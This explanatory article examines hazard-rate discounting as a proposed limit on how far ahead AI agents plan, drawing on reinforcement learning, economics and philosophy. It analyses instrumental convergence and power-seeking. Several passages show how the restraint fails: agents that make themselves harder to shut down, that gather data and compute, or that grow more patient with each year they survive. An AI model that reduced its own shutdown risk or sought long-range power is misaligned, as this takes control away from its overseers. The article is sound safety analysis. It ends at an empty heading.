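# Hazard-rate discounting as a limit on how far ahead AI agents plan

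## What does it mean to discount reward at a hazard rate?

Hazard-rate discounting multiplies each future reward by the probability that an agent's present action will still matter when the reward arrives. If that probability falls by about a tenth every year, a reward one year away counts for about nine tenths as much as the same reward today, and a reward ten years away counts for a little over a third as much. Some writers on AI safety hope that this rule would restrain AI systems, since a system that gives distant rewards little weight has little reason to spend years gathering power.

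### An agent that maximises discounted reward

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent's task is to find the best policy.

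"Best" needs a definition, and the obvious one fails. As Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out, the plain sum of rewards over an endless run may be infinite. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step would then tie. The most popular repair is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and to add up the results:

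r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If no reward is larger than M, this sum cannot exceed M/(1−γ), so the agent can compare totals again. Suppose the agent can have 10 now or 12 in two steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.95, it is worth about 10.83, so the agent waits.

Engineers often choose γ for convenience. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) note that the size of γ affects how stably an algorithm learns, and that practitioners have come to tune it like any other setting. A γ chosen this way doesn't describe anything in the world, but Dewanto and Gallagher identify environments where γ does. There it may reflect an interest rate, or the chance that something beyond the agent's control ends the run, such as an engine failure or someone shutting down the robot. Hazard-rate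 discounting bases γ on that chance.

### Why random stopping and discounting give the same values

Two agents act in the same environment. The discounting agent runs forever and weights the reward at step t by γ^t. The stoppable agent does not discount, but after every step it stops for good with probability 1−γ and earns nothing after that. What is a given policy worth to each agent?

1. The stoppable agent collects r₀ for certain, because it has not yet faced a chance of stopping.
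2. It collects r₁ only if it gets through the first chance of stopping, which has probability γ.
3. It collects r₂ only if it gets through two such chances. They are independent, so the probability is γ × γ = γ².
4. By the same reasoning it is still running at step t with probability γ^t.

The stoppable agent's expected total is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the same as the discounting agent's sum. (If the rewards are uncertain, their expected values replace them.) The two sums are equal for every policy, so both agents rank all policies the same way. In the earlier example, a stoppable agent with a 10% chance of stopping after each step has an 81% chance of collecting the 12, so the expected reward is again 9.72.

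Dewanto and Gallagher take this identity from Puterman's 1994 book on Markov decision processes. Fedus and colleagues prove a version for the values of individual actions. They multiply every transition probability in the environment by γ, which leaves a 1−γ chance of dying at each step. The undiscounted value of each action in each state of this modified environment then equals its discounted value in the original.

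The equivalence holds only for average total reward. An agent that can be stopped may collect one reward or ten thousand, and a risk-averse agent would care about that spread. One assumption behind the equivalence is that the chance of stopping stays the same regardless of the agent's state or actions. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on either.

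The other assumption is that nothing after the stop counts. This suits an agent that must be present to collect a stream of reward, but it suits other goals less well. An agent that plants a forest for timber loses the value of the planting if a fire destroys the trees, but it may lose nothing if it goes offline the day after planting. In general, the event that matters is a nullifying event, after which the earlier action no longer affects its intended outcome, and shutdown is a nullifying event only for some goals.

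### From steps to years

Nullifying events happen in clock time, so it helps to drop the steps. Statisticians who study how long it takes for an event to occur call their field survival analysis, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, carry its definitions over to discounting. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate λ is the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In a short interval dt, the survival probability therefore shrinks by λ·S(t)·dt. If λ is constant, the function that shrinks in this way from a starting value of 1 is

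S(t) = e^(−λt).

An agent whose steps last Δ gets through one step with probability e^(−λΔ), and this is its discount factor:

γ = e^(−λΔ), or equally λ = −ln(γ)/Δ.

The exponential curve is the only memoryless survival function, as Schultheis and colleagues note. The agent's chance of surviving the next year is the same however long it has already survived. So if it prefers the larger, later of two rewards today, it will still prefer that reward when both are closer. An agent that does not know λ loses this consistency, and its weights can follow a hyperbolic curve such as 1/(1+kt) instead.

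A hazard rate λ is easier to grasp as an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon, 1/λ, is the average wait until the event and also the total weight the agent gives to the future (the area under the curve e^(−λt)). Counted in steps, it is 1/(1−γ), which is nearly the same length of time when the steps are short. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Setting e^(−λt) = 1/2 gives ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

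| Hazard rate λ (per year) | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight after one day | Weight after one year | Weight after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 693 years | 0.999997 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 0.9997 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 1 year | 253 days | 0.997 | 0.368 | 0.000045 |
| 50 | 7.3 days | 5.1 days | 0.872 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

A hazard rate can be larger than 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. At λ = 1 per year, the event has about a 63% chance of happening within a year. At λ = 50 per year, it happens after about a week on average. The agent also gives some weight to rewards beyond the effective horizon. A reward at the horizon keeps 37% of its weight, and rewards beyond it get 37% of the agent's total weight. The weights in the bottom row are tiny but not zero, so a large enough reward can make up for a small weight.

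A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the time step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process with one-hour steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.018 a year and an effective horizon of 56 years, although a γ so close to 1 looks like no discounting at all.

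The term "discount rate" is also ambiguous. Economists use it for the speed at which weights fall, so a rate of zero means perfect patience. Some writers on AI use it for γ, where zero means no patience at all. It is safer to call γ the "discount factor" and λ the "discount rate."

### Two claims that need separate arguments

The proposal to discount an AI agent's rewards at the hazard rate includes two claims. The first, about correctness, is that the true hazard rate is the right discount rate, meaning that an agent should care less about a later reward exactly to the extent that its action may no longer matter by then. The second, about safety, is that an agent that discounted this way would seek less long-range power.

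The safety claim addresses a worry about what capable agents would do by default. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including survival and resources. He argued that an agent whose goal extends into the future can do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Power-seeking means choosing actions because they widen what the agent can later achieve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by defining the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions and rescaled. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more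 power. This measure includes γ, so the power of a state depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

In one footnote of his paper, Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a dominant AI might not develop some technology, since the rate would discourage investment. In another, he describes a case where discounting doesn't have this effect, in which an agent that discounts exponentially is already spreading through space. Discounting reduces the present value of whatever a probe sent in the distant future would gather, but it reduces the present value of the resources needed to send it by the same factor, so the agent has no reason to stop.

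Neither claim implies the other. The industrial process above has a true hazard rate of about 0.018 a year, and a correct agent in charge of it would plan over decades. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a forum post on AI control, mentions agent designs with discount rates of 90% per second, meant to ensure short time horizons. That is a λ of roughly 73 million a year, about four billion times the rate for the industrial process. A rate that high might be safe, but it cannot be the true hazard rate of a useful system, because the system would have a 90% chance of failing within the next second. The proposal is most attractive where one rate would satisfy both claims, and whether one exists depends on the hazards an actual agent faces.

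The idea seems to have no single founding text. Fedus and colleagues trace discounted utility to Samuelson in 1937 and the link between hazard and time preference to Sozou in 1998, neither of whom was writing about AI safety. The application to AI safety developed mostly in informal discussion. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, another forum post, proposes an AI that only answers questions and whose utility is permanently zero after a set date, so that it would gain nothing from slow schemes of deception. Its author reported that a quick search had found no earlier discussion, though a note at the end of the page links the idea to "myopia".

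A myopic agent gives no weight to consequences beyond some near limit, often the current step or episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats the case γ = 0, in which only the immediate reward counts, and distinguishes an agent that thinks myopically from one that was only trained myopically. A hazard-rate agent gets closer to myopia as λ grows but never becomes fully myopic, because its weights never reach zero. Both approaches can make an agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists limited planning horizons as a possible safety measure but cautions that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, which many uses require.

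### Three ways to build such an agent

Designers can leave the agent's objective undiscounted and put the hazard in its model of the world instead (a modelled hazard). The agent then predicts when it might stop or lose its effect, and distant rewards count for less because it is less sure of getting them. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalise this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. They prove that every policy then has the same value as it would if death were a state that gives zero reward and that the agent can never leave. The agent can therefore take death into account without having a concept of it. The shortfall can vary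 with the agent's history and the action it is considering, which makes a modelled hazard more accurate than a single γ but also means that the agent may be able to lower the hazard.

Alternatively, designers can write a fixed discount rate ρ into the objective, which stays the same whatever the agent does or learns. This gives them direct control over the effective horizon, but the rate does not adapt if the real hazard changes, and the hazard can be counted twice. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that has a discount factor γ and also faces a probability p of shutdown at each step, so its effective factor is γ(1−p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the effective factor is 0.9801, and a steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 50, compared with 100 without the shutdown risk. In continuous time, the discount rate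 and the hazard rate λ add to ρ + λ. So if designers set ρ equal to the true hazard and the agent's world model contains the same hazard, the agent discounts at twice the rate the correctness claim allows.

In a third design, people re-estimate the hazard rate from time to time. The agent evaluates every plan as if the current rate would last forever and does not try to forecast the next revision. Suppose the rate is 0.1 a year and the agent can have 50 now or 100 in five years. The later reward is worth about 61 now, so the agent waits. If the designers then raise the rate to 0.2, a reward of 100 five years away is worth only about 37, and an agent facing the same choice takes the 50.

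The nearest precedent is *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, which proposes that designers revise a discounting agent's utility function at intervals so that the agent doesn't try to travel back in time. If an agent discounts at 10% a year from a fixed starting date, then after 70 years a reward in the present has only about 0.1% of the weight of a reward at the start. If the agent also thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, its best plan is to look for a way back. The post's remedy is to keep reducing the weight on the past and to compensate the agent for the utility it loses with each revision.

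## Which kinds of uncertainty justify caring less about the future?

Hazard-rate discounting gives a later reward less weight only because something may go wrong in the meantime. Many people also give it less weight simply because it is later, which economists call pure time preference. Someone with pure time preference would choose a certain benefit this year over an equally large and certain one next year. Assessing the correctness claim requires distinguishing these two reasons, because philosophers have criticized pure time preference for over a century but have mostly not objected to discounting for risk.

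### Delay and risk

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick argued that people's happiness matters equally whenever they live. Frank Ramsey agreed in his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. Curing a headache, for example, seems equally worthwhile in any year. Derek Parfit added in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that defenders of a discount rate are often concerned about something other than time itself, such as the unreliability of distant predictions. He thought they should account for that factor directly, since it only roughly correlates with time.

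Pure time preference also has defenders. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, giving future people's welfare equal weight would require the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income. Others point out that undiscounted sums over an endless future may be infinite, which is also one reason reinforcement learning uses γ. Neither argument is much use to designers of AI agents. Arrow's argument concerns how much living people can be morally required to give up, and if rewards are bounded, any positive discount rate makes the sums finite, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent a year.

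Discounting for risk is less controversial. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, gave economists their standard model of a consumer who doesn't know how long she will live. She maximises

∫ S(t) · α(t) · u(c(t)) dt,

where c(t) is her consumption at age t, u is the utility she gets from it, S(t) is the probability that she is still alive, and α(t) is her pure time preference. A perfectly patient consumer has α(t) = 1 at every age, but she still gives less weight to consumption at 95 than at 40. Her mortality only affects the value of what she consumes herself, though. Money that she leaves to her children is just as useful to them after her death.

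The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discounted future people's welfare at 0.1% a year solely because humanity might become extinct. A constant rate of 0.1% implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. The Review called this its rate of pure time preference, although it is a hazard rate. Its discount rate for goods was higher, at 1.4%, because it expected consumption to grow by 1.3% a year and an extra pound benefits a richer person less. An agent whose reward already measures what it values doesn't need this adjustment for growing consumption.

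### When does an action stop mattering?

Extinction would end the benefits of every climate policy, but most actions stop mattering much sooner. The philosopher Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* with what he calls exogenous nullifying events. He uses them to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Suppose an action aims to put the world in state S. Whatever the agent did earlier, a negative nullifying event takes the world out of S, and a positive one puts it into S.

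Positive events are easy to overlook. When an agent fixes a bug in a program, the fix loses its value if someone deletes the program, but also if a colleague would have fixed the bug by then anyway. Let a be the rate of negative events and b the rate of positive events. Whether or not the agent acts, the probability P that the world is in S changes at the rate

dP/dt = −aP + b(1 − P).

Write P₁ for this probability if the agent acts and P₀ for the probability if it doesn't. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

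d(P₁ − P₀)/dt = −(a + b)(P₁ − P₀),

so the difference that the action makes shrinks as e^(−(a+b)t). If a is 0.1 a year and b is 0.4, the agent should discount the value of the fix at 0.5 a year. That is an effective horizon of two years, although the program will last ten years on average.

Tarsney's main example is a philanthropist with $1 million to give. She can pay for public health programmes in developing countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, or for research that reduces the risk of human extinction. Tarsney counts the value of the health programmes as 1 unit. He starts the clock a thousand years from now and calculates the expected value of the research as

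p × ∫₀ᵀ (vₑ + vₛ · n((t − tₗ)s)) × e^(−rt) dt.

The expression in brackets is the yearly value of having a civilisation on Earth and around the stars it has settled. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | Value on Earth per year | 600,000 units |
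| vₛ | Value per settled star per year | 30,000 units |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| tₗ | Start of settlement | 0 |
| T | End of the period that counts | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Nullifying events per year | A range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹ |

Tarsney deliberately chooses a pessimistic value for p. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of the total humanity could work, so it raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of a percentage point.

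On these numbers, the research beats the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year. If people never settle other stars, the value of the research is roughly p × vₑ/r, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/r, so r has to be below about 0.000000012. More generous values of p and vₑ raise this second threshold to 0.006. But r has the largest effect. In the version with space settlement, reducing r from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ multiplies the value of the research by more than 10¹⁷.

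Tarsney remarks that the chance of losing the effect "acts like a discount rate," which is the correctness claim in another setting. But his r measures how long the effect of the grant lasts, not the philanthropist's own lifespan. If she set r to her own risk of death, say 1% a year, the research would be worth about a millionth as much as the health programmes, even though the discounting starts only after a thousand years. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it discounted every effect of its actions by its own risk of shutdown. Tarsney also assumes that nullifying events are independent of the agent's choice, which is not true of an agent that can make itself harder to shut down.

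### What each hazard discounts

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to look after its pipes and pumps. At least five things could make the agent's present work stop mattering, and they affect different rewards.

The company might shut the agent down or replace it, so the agent should give less weight to future work that it has to be running to do. If it adjusts the pumps every hour, the savings from next year's adjustments depend on it still running then, whereas a new pipe keeps carrying water after the agent is gone. For a plan with several stages, the risk of shutdown lowers the plan's weight only until the agent finishes the last stage. Replacement matters less if the new agent continues the same plan.

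All this assumes that the agent cares about the water supply itself, not just about reward that it has to be running to receive. If it does care about the water supply, a high risk of shutdown may even be a reason to make lasting changes while it can.

The company may cancel a task. If it drops a new pumping station after the agent has ordered parts, the parts lose most of their value, but repairs elsewhere in the network keep theirs. Each task therefore needs its own discount rate. The rate also changes over the life of a task, since a company is much more likely to abandon a half-planned station than one that already supplies a town.

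The company may change its mind about what it wants. An agent that aims to do whatever the company wants at the time should give less weight to preparations that the company may not want later. But a discount factor can only shrink a benefit towards zero, while a change of mind can turn it into a harm. Say that the managers want a reservoir full, and that at a rate of 0.1 a year they switch for good to wanting it empty. If a full reservoir is worth 1 to them before the switch and −1 after it, its expected value at time t is

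e^(−0.1t) − (1 − e^(−0.1t)) = 2e^(−0.1t) − 1,

which turns negative after 6.9 years. If the agent's own goal is to keep the reservoir full no matter what the managers want, their change of mind is only a hazard if they act on it, for example by draining the reservoir or stopping the agent.

The world may undo the effect of an action. Pipes corrode and pumps wear out whether or not the agent is still running. This hazard is the closest to Tarsney's r, and it varies enormously between effects, since a pump setting may last an hour and a pipe a century. Tarsney notes that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it would probably still be there in a million years, although the difference this made to the world would be unimportant.

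Finally, the effects of an action may continue after the agent can no longer predict whether they will be good or bad. One forum commenter compares blocking in someone's parked car with killing them. Nobody can say whether the delay will have made the driver's life better or worse ten years later, so its remote effects roughly cancel out in expectation. But a driver who is killed today will certainly still be dead in ten years.

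The correct discounts can differ widely, as some invented rates show. Suppose the company replaces its agents at a rate of 0.5 a year and closes parts of its network at 0.02 a year, and that new pipes fail at 0.01 a year. A fatal accident also has a nullifying event, since the victim might have died of something else by then. For a middle-aged victim, the rate of such deaths might be 0.003 a year.

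| Reward or loss | Hazards that apply | Rate per year | Weight after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from the agent's future pump adjustments | Replacement, closure | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Water from a new pipe | Closure, pipe failure | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Years of life lost in a fatal accident | Death from another cause | 0.003 | 0.97 |

No single rate fits all three rows. At 0.52, the agent would value water from the new pipe in ten years at less than 1% of the same water today, so it would patch leaks when it should replace pipes. At 0.03, it would put far too much weight on pump adjustments that it will probably never make. Tarsney reached a similar conclusion about climate policy in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, where he considers discount rates at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind them.

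These differences are a problem for the safety claim. Accurate hazard rates give the most weight to the effects that are hardest to undo, such as human extinction or an AI system's permanent hold on power. If an agent counts such an outcome as a gain, correct discounting will do less to deter it from pursuing that outcome than almost any other.

### Counting the same hazard twice

An agent with a modelled hazard already takes it into account without a discount rate. If it maximises expected utility, it values an action by adding up

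P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

over all possible outcomes. If the company may close part of the network, the outcomes with a closure already have their share of the probability, and discounting for closure as well counts it twice. Suppose the agent can save the company 40 now or 100 in six years, and the hazard rate is 0.1 a year. The later saving has an expected value of about 55, so the agent should wait. If the agent has the hazard in its model and also discounts at 0.1, it values the later saving at only 30 and takes the 40. By the standard of the correctness claim itself, that is a mistake.

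This objection creates a dilemma for the proposal. If the discount only restates the probabilities that an expected-utility agent already uses, it adds no restraint, because the agent would make the same choices without it. A higher rate does add restraint, but the excess is pure time preference, which no hazard justifies. Designers might still want that preference, and an agent can hold it consistently. They would then have to defend the rate as a safety measure that gives up some benefits, since they could no longer call it correct.

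The dilemma doesn't apply when the agent's model leaves out the hazard. A reinforcement learning simulator may run forever even though the real system won't, and γ can then account for the missing chance of stopping.

Forum commenters have disagreed about whether to build a discount rate into an agent. In a discussion of an imagined AI that wants paperclips as soon as possible, one commenter objected that its discount rate was higher than was justified. The commenter thought a rational agent should end up with a rate that matches reality, such as the rate at which paperclips decay. In another discussion, a commenter argued against putting such a rate into the utility function, because how much an agent should discount depends on its chance of survival and on how well it can predict and influence events, all of which change. The commenter thought the agent should work out the discount as it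 goes along, and that a machine with little chance of dying would have few reasons left to discount. The commenter's opponent replied that he had never wanted to put such practical considerations into the utility function and was defending discounting as a fundamental part of what an agent values.

The water company example supports the commenter who would let the agent calculate its own discount, since no single built-in discount can match reality for both pumps and pipes. But an agent that does this will also plan further ahead whenever it becomes harder to stop or better at predicting. Its behaviour will be more accurate, but the designers will have no fixed limit to rely on.

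### Shorter plans for agents with poor models

Prediction error also provides a separate argument for a low γ, one that doesn't involve caring less about later rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation factor, γ_eval, determines how good a policy is. The planning factor, γ, is the one an agent uses to compute a policy from its own model, which it has estimated from limited data. The paper shows that planning with a γ smaller than γ_eval can produce a policy that scores better under γ_eval than planning with γ_eval itself.

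Their explanation is overfitting, which happens when a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward in every state, so only one policy can be best (barring ties), whatever its model predicts. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some model, so an agent with a faulty model has more chances to choose a bad one. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them become candidates once γ is high enough, unless every state offers the same top reward.

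They also proved a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is no more than

R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π|/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The sum is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, which rises as n grows.

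The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ in practice. In a world with ten states and two actions, with R = 1, δ = 0.05 and both discount factors at 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. If all 1,024 policies are candidates, the agent would have to try each action in each state about 270,000 times before the bound fell below that maximum.

The experiments are better evidence of how large the effect can be. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size, set γ_eval to 0.99, and estimated a model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each. They tried planning factors from 0 to 0.99. In a typical world, the loss was high at both ends of this range and lowest in the middle. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. These values give an effective horizon of about two or three steps, compared with 100 for γ_eval.

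No fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but the researchers got close to the best result each time by choosing γ with cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model. They found a similar pattern in a search algorithm with an accurate model but limited computing time. The best search depth increased as they raised the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

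Jiang and colleagues had not established how quickly the number of candidate policies grows with γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it appears to grow gradually, which makes γ a useful control. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chose a different horizon for each state, because a model can be accurate in some states and poor in others. In *POMRL* (2022), good prior knowledge raised the best planning factor, just as more data did.

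In all of this research, distant rewards keep their full value under the evaluation factor. The agent makes short plans because longer ones would turn out worse even by that standard. If it could choose its own horizon, it would have a reason to gather more data and computing power, since both would improve its longer plans. A limit that depends on model error is weakest for the most capable agents, the ones the safety claim is mainly about.

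Looking further ahead can also bring no benefit. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines a battery planning window beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit. It treats the best window under uncertainty as a separate quantity.

Model error still limits planning in recent systems. *HaM-World* (2026) tested an agent that uses a learned model to simulate short sequences of actions, and varied only how far ahead the agent planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's usual horizon, and planning took more than three times as much computation. The agent replans from a new observation after every step, so a short planning horizon doesn't confine it to short tasks.

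A model that predicts the next step more accurately doesn't necessarily support longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-horizon planning. This is possibly because a more accurate model leads the planner to choose near-maximal actions, which go unpenalised until the end of the plan. But the versions also differed in how much past context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations. The useful horizon may therefore grow less steadily with accuracy than the 2015 experiments suggest.

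## What happens when the agent does not know the hazard rate?

The weight e^(−λt) is right only for an agent that knows λ, and a newly deployed agent usually doesn't. Its owner may replace it next month or keep it for ten years, and the agent may have little evidence either way. Such an agent should give the distant future much more weight than an agent that knows the rate, even if both expect the same hazard on average.

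### Averaging over possible rates

Suppose an agent thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 a year, which averages to 1. An agent that knew the rate was 1 would give a reward ten years away a weight of e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The uncertain agent's weight is the probability that its action will still matter in ten years. That probability is 0.37 if λ is 0.1 and practically zero if λ is 1.9, so the average is 0.18, about 4,000 times the weight at the known rate.

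Fedus and colleagues take the general version from Peter Sozou's 1998 paper on uncertain hazard rates. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what an agent believes before it sees any evidence. Sozou used an exponential prior with mean k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. The weight on a reward at time t is then the average of e^(−λt) over this prior:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

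This is the hyperbolic curve, which also fits the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than an exponential does. With k = 1, a reward ten years away has a weight of 1/11. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a plan that yields 10,000 in ten years. An agent that knows λ is 1 values the plan at 0.45 and rejects it, while an agent with only the exponential prior values it at 909 and accepts it. This difference matters to the safety claim because a slow plan to gain power would also involve giving something up now for a very large reward later.

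How unsure does the agent have to be? The exponential prior belongs to a larger family, the Gamma distributions, which have two parameters, α₀ and β₀, and a mean of α₀/β₀. Schultheis and colleagues give the weight for any member of the family:

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀.

Setting α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1/k gives Sozou's curve. If α₀ and β₀ are equal, the mean hazard rate is 1, and larger values of both describe an agent that is more confident in that estimate.

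| α₀ = β₀ | Standard deviation of λ | Weight after ten years | Value now of 10,000 in ten years | Estimated hazard after surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 909 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.028 | 278 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.00098 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.000073 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| λ known | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.45 | 1 |

An agent that knows the rate to within about 10% still rejects the plan. At about 30%, it accepts.

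The exponential prior also brings back the problem of infinite sums. The area under 1/(1 + kt) up to time t is ln(1 + kt)/k, which grows without limit, so a steady reward of 1 a year has infinite value. Schultheis and colleagues prove that this happens whenever α₀ is 1 or less. When α₀ is above 1, the effective horizon is β₀/(α₀ − 1), which is two years in the second row of the table. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

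### The lowest possible rate

High hazard rates matter less and less at long delays, because an agent that faces one has almost no chance of getting that far. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the same argument about interest rates. He imagined several scenarios for the future, each with its own rate rⱼ and probability pⱼ, and asked which single rate would match their average discount factor. The answer is a weighted average of the rates,

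R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) · rⱼ(t),

where each weight wⱼ(t) is proportional to pⱼ times the discount factor in that scenario. As t grows, the scenario with the lowest long-run rate ends up with all the weight, however improbable it was at the start. In the example with two possible rates, R is 1 at first, 0.36 after one year and 0.11 after three, and it then approaches 0.1.

An exponential prior includes hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero, so R keeps falling towards zero. A small chance of perfect safety has a similar effect. If an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that nothing will ever stop it, every future reward has a weight of at least 0.01.

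A guaranteed minimum hazard would limit this effect. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the weight after 30 years is about 0.00000001, compared with 0.03 under Sozou's prior. But the weight after ten years is 0.00067, so the agent would still accept the plan that pays 10,000. Designers could also set a minimum discount rate by writing a fixed rate ρ into the objective, although ρ would be pure time preference. The agent's total rate would then be ρ + k/(1 + kt), which never falls below ρ.

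Economists have disputed Weitzman's argument. He assumed that people should invest in any project with a positive expected net present value. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* criticises this assumption as arbitrary, although its own model supports his conclusion qualitatively. If investors instead compare projects by their expected value at some distant date, the highest rate comes to dominate. The dispute doesn't carry over to hazard rates, because the rules of probability require an agent to calculate its chance of surviving ten years by averaging its chances under each possible rate.

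### Survival as evidence

An agent that has run for ten years has learned something about its hazard rate. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its prior for each λ by e^(−λt), the chance of surviving for t years at that rate. With Sozou's prior, the result is another exponential distribution, whose mean is k/(1 + kt). For k = 1, the estimated hazard is therefore

1/(1 + t).

The agent's estimate of the hazard rate falls from 1 to 0.5 after one year, to 0.1 after nine, and to 0.01 after 99. The agent's half-life grows as the estimate falls. A new agent gives half weight to a reward one year away, and a nine-year-old agent gives half weight to a reward ten years away. Any restraint from the hazard is therefore strongest when the agent is new and weakens with each year it isn't shut down.

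Schultheis and colleagues simulated this growing patience. In one task, an agent receives a steady income and can either spend it for immediate reward or put it in an account that pays interest. At first it spends, because it may not last long enough to collect the interest. Later, when it estimates a lower risk, it starts to invest. In another task, the agent moves along a line to a small reward nearby, stays there for a while, and then sets off for a larger reward further away. In both tasks, an agent with exponential discounting follows the same policy throughout.

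So far λ has been constant, but real hazards may rise with age, because companies tend to replace old software. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, raises this problem for people, whose risk of death increases after childhood. He replies that people also differ in frailty, so someone who is still alive has reason to think she is less frail than she feared. Her estimated hazard falls if this learning outweighs the effect of ageing.

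The same can happen to an AI agent. Suppose that its hazard at age t, in years, is θt, so that the risk rises steadily, and that it has an exponential prior with mean 1 for θ. If it survives to age t, its estimated hazard is t/(1 + t²/2). This estimate peaks at 0.71 after 1.4 years and falls to 0.20 by year ten, although the actual hazard keeps rising. But if the agent knows it will be retired on a date it cannot change, surviving until then gives it no reason to expect to survive any longer.

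### Does the agent change its mind?

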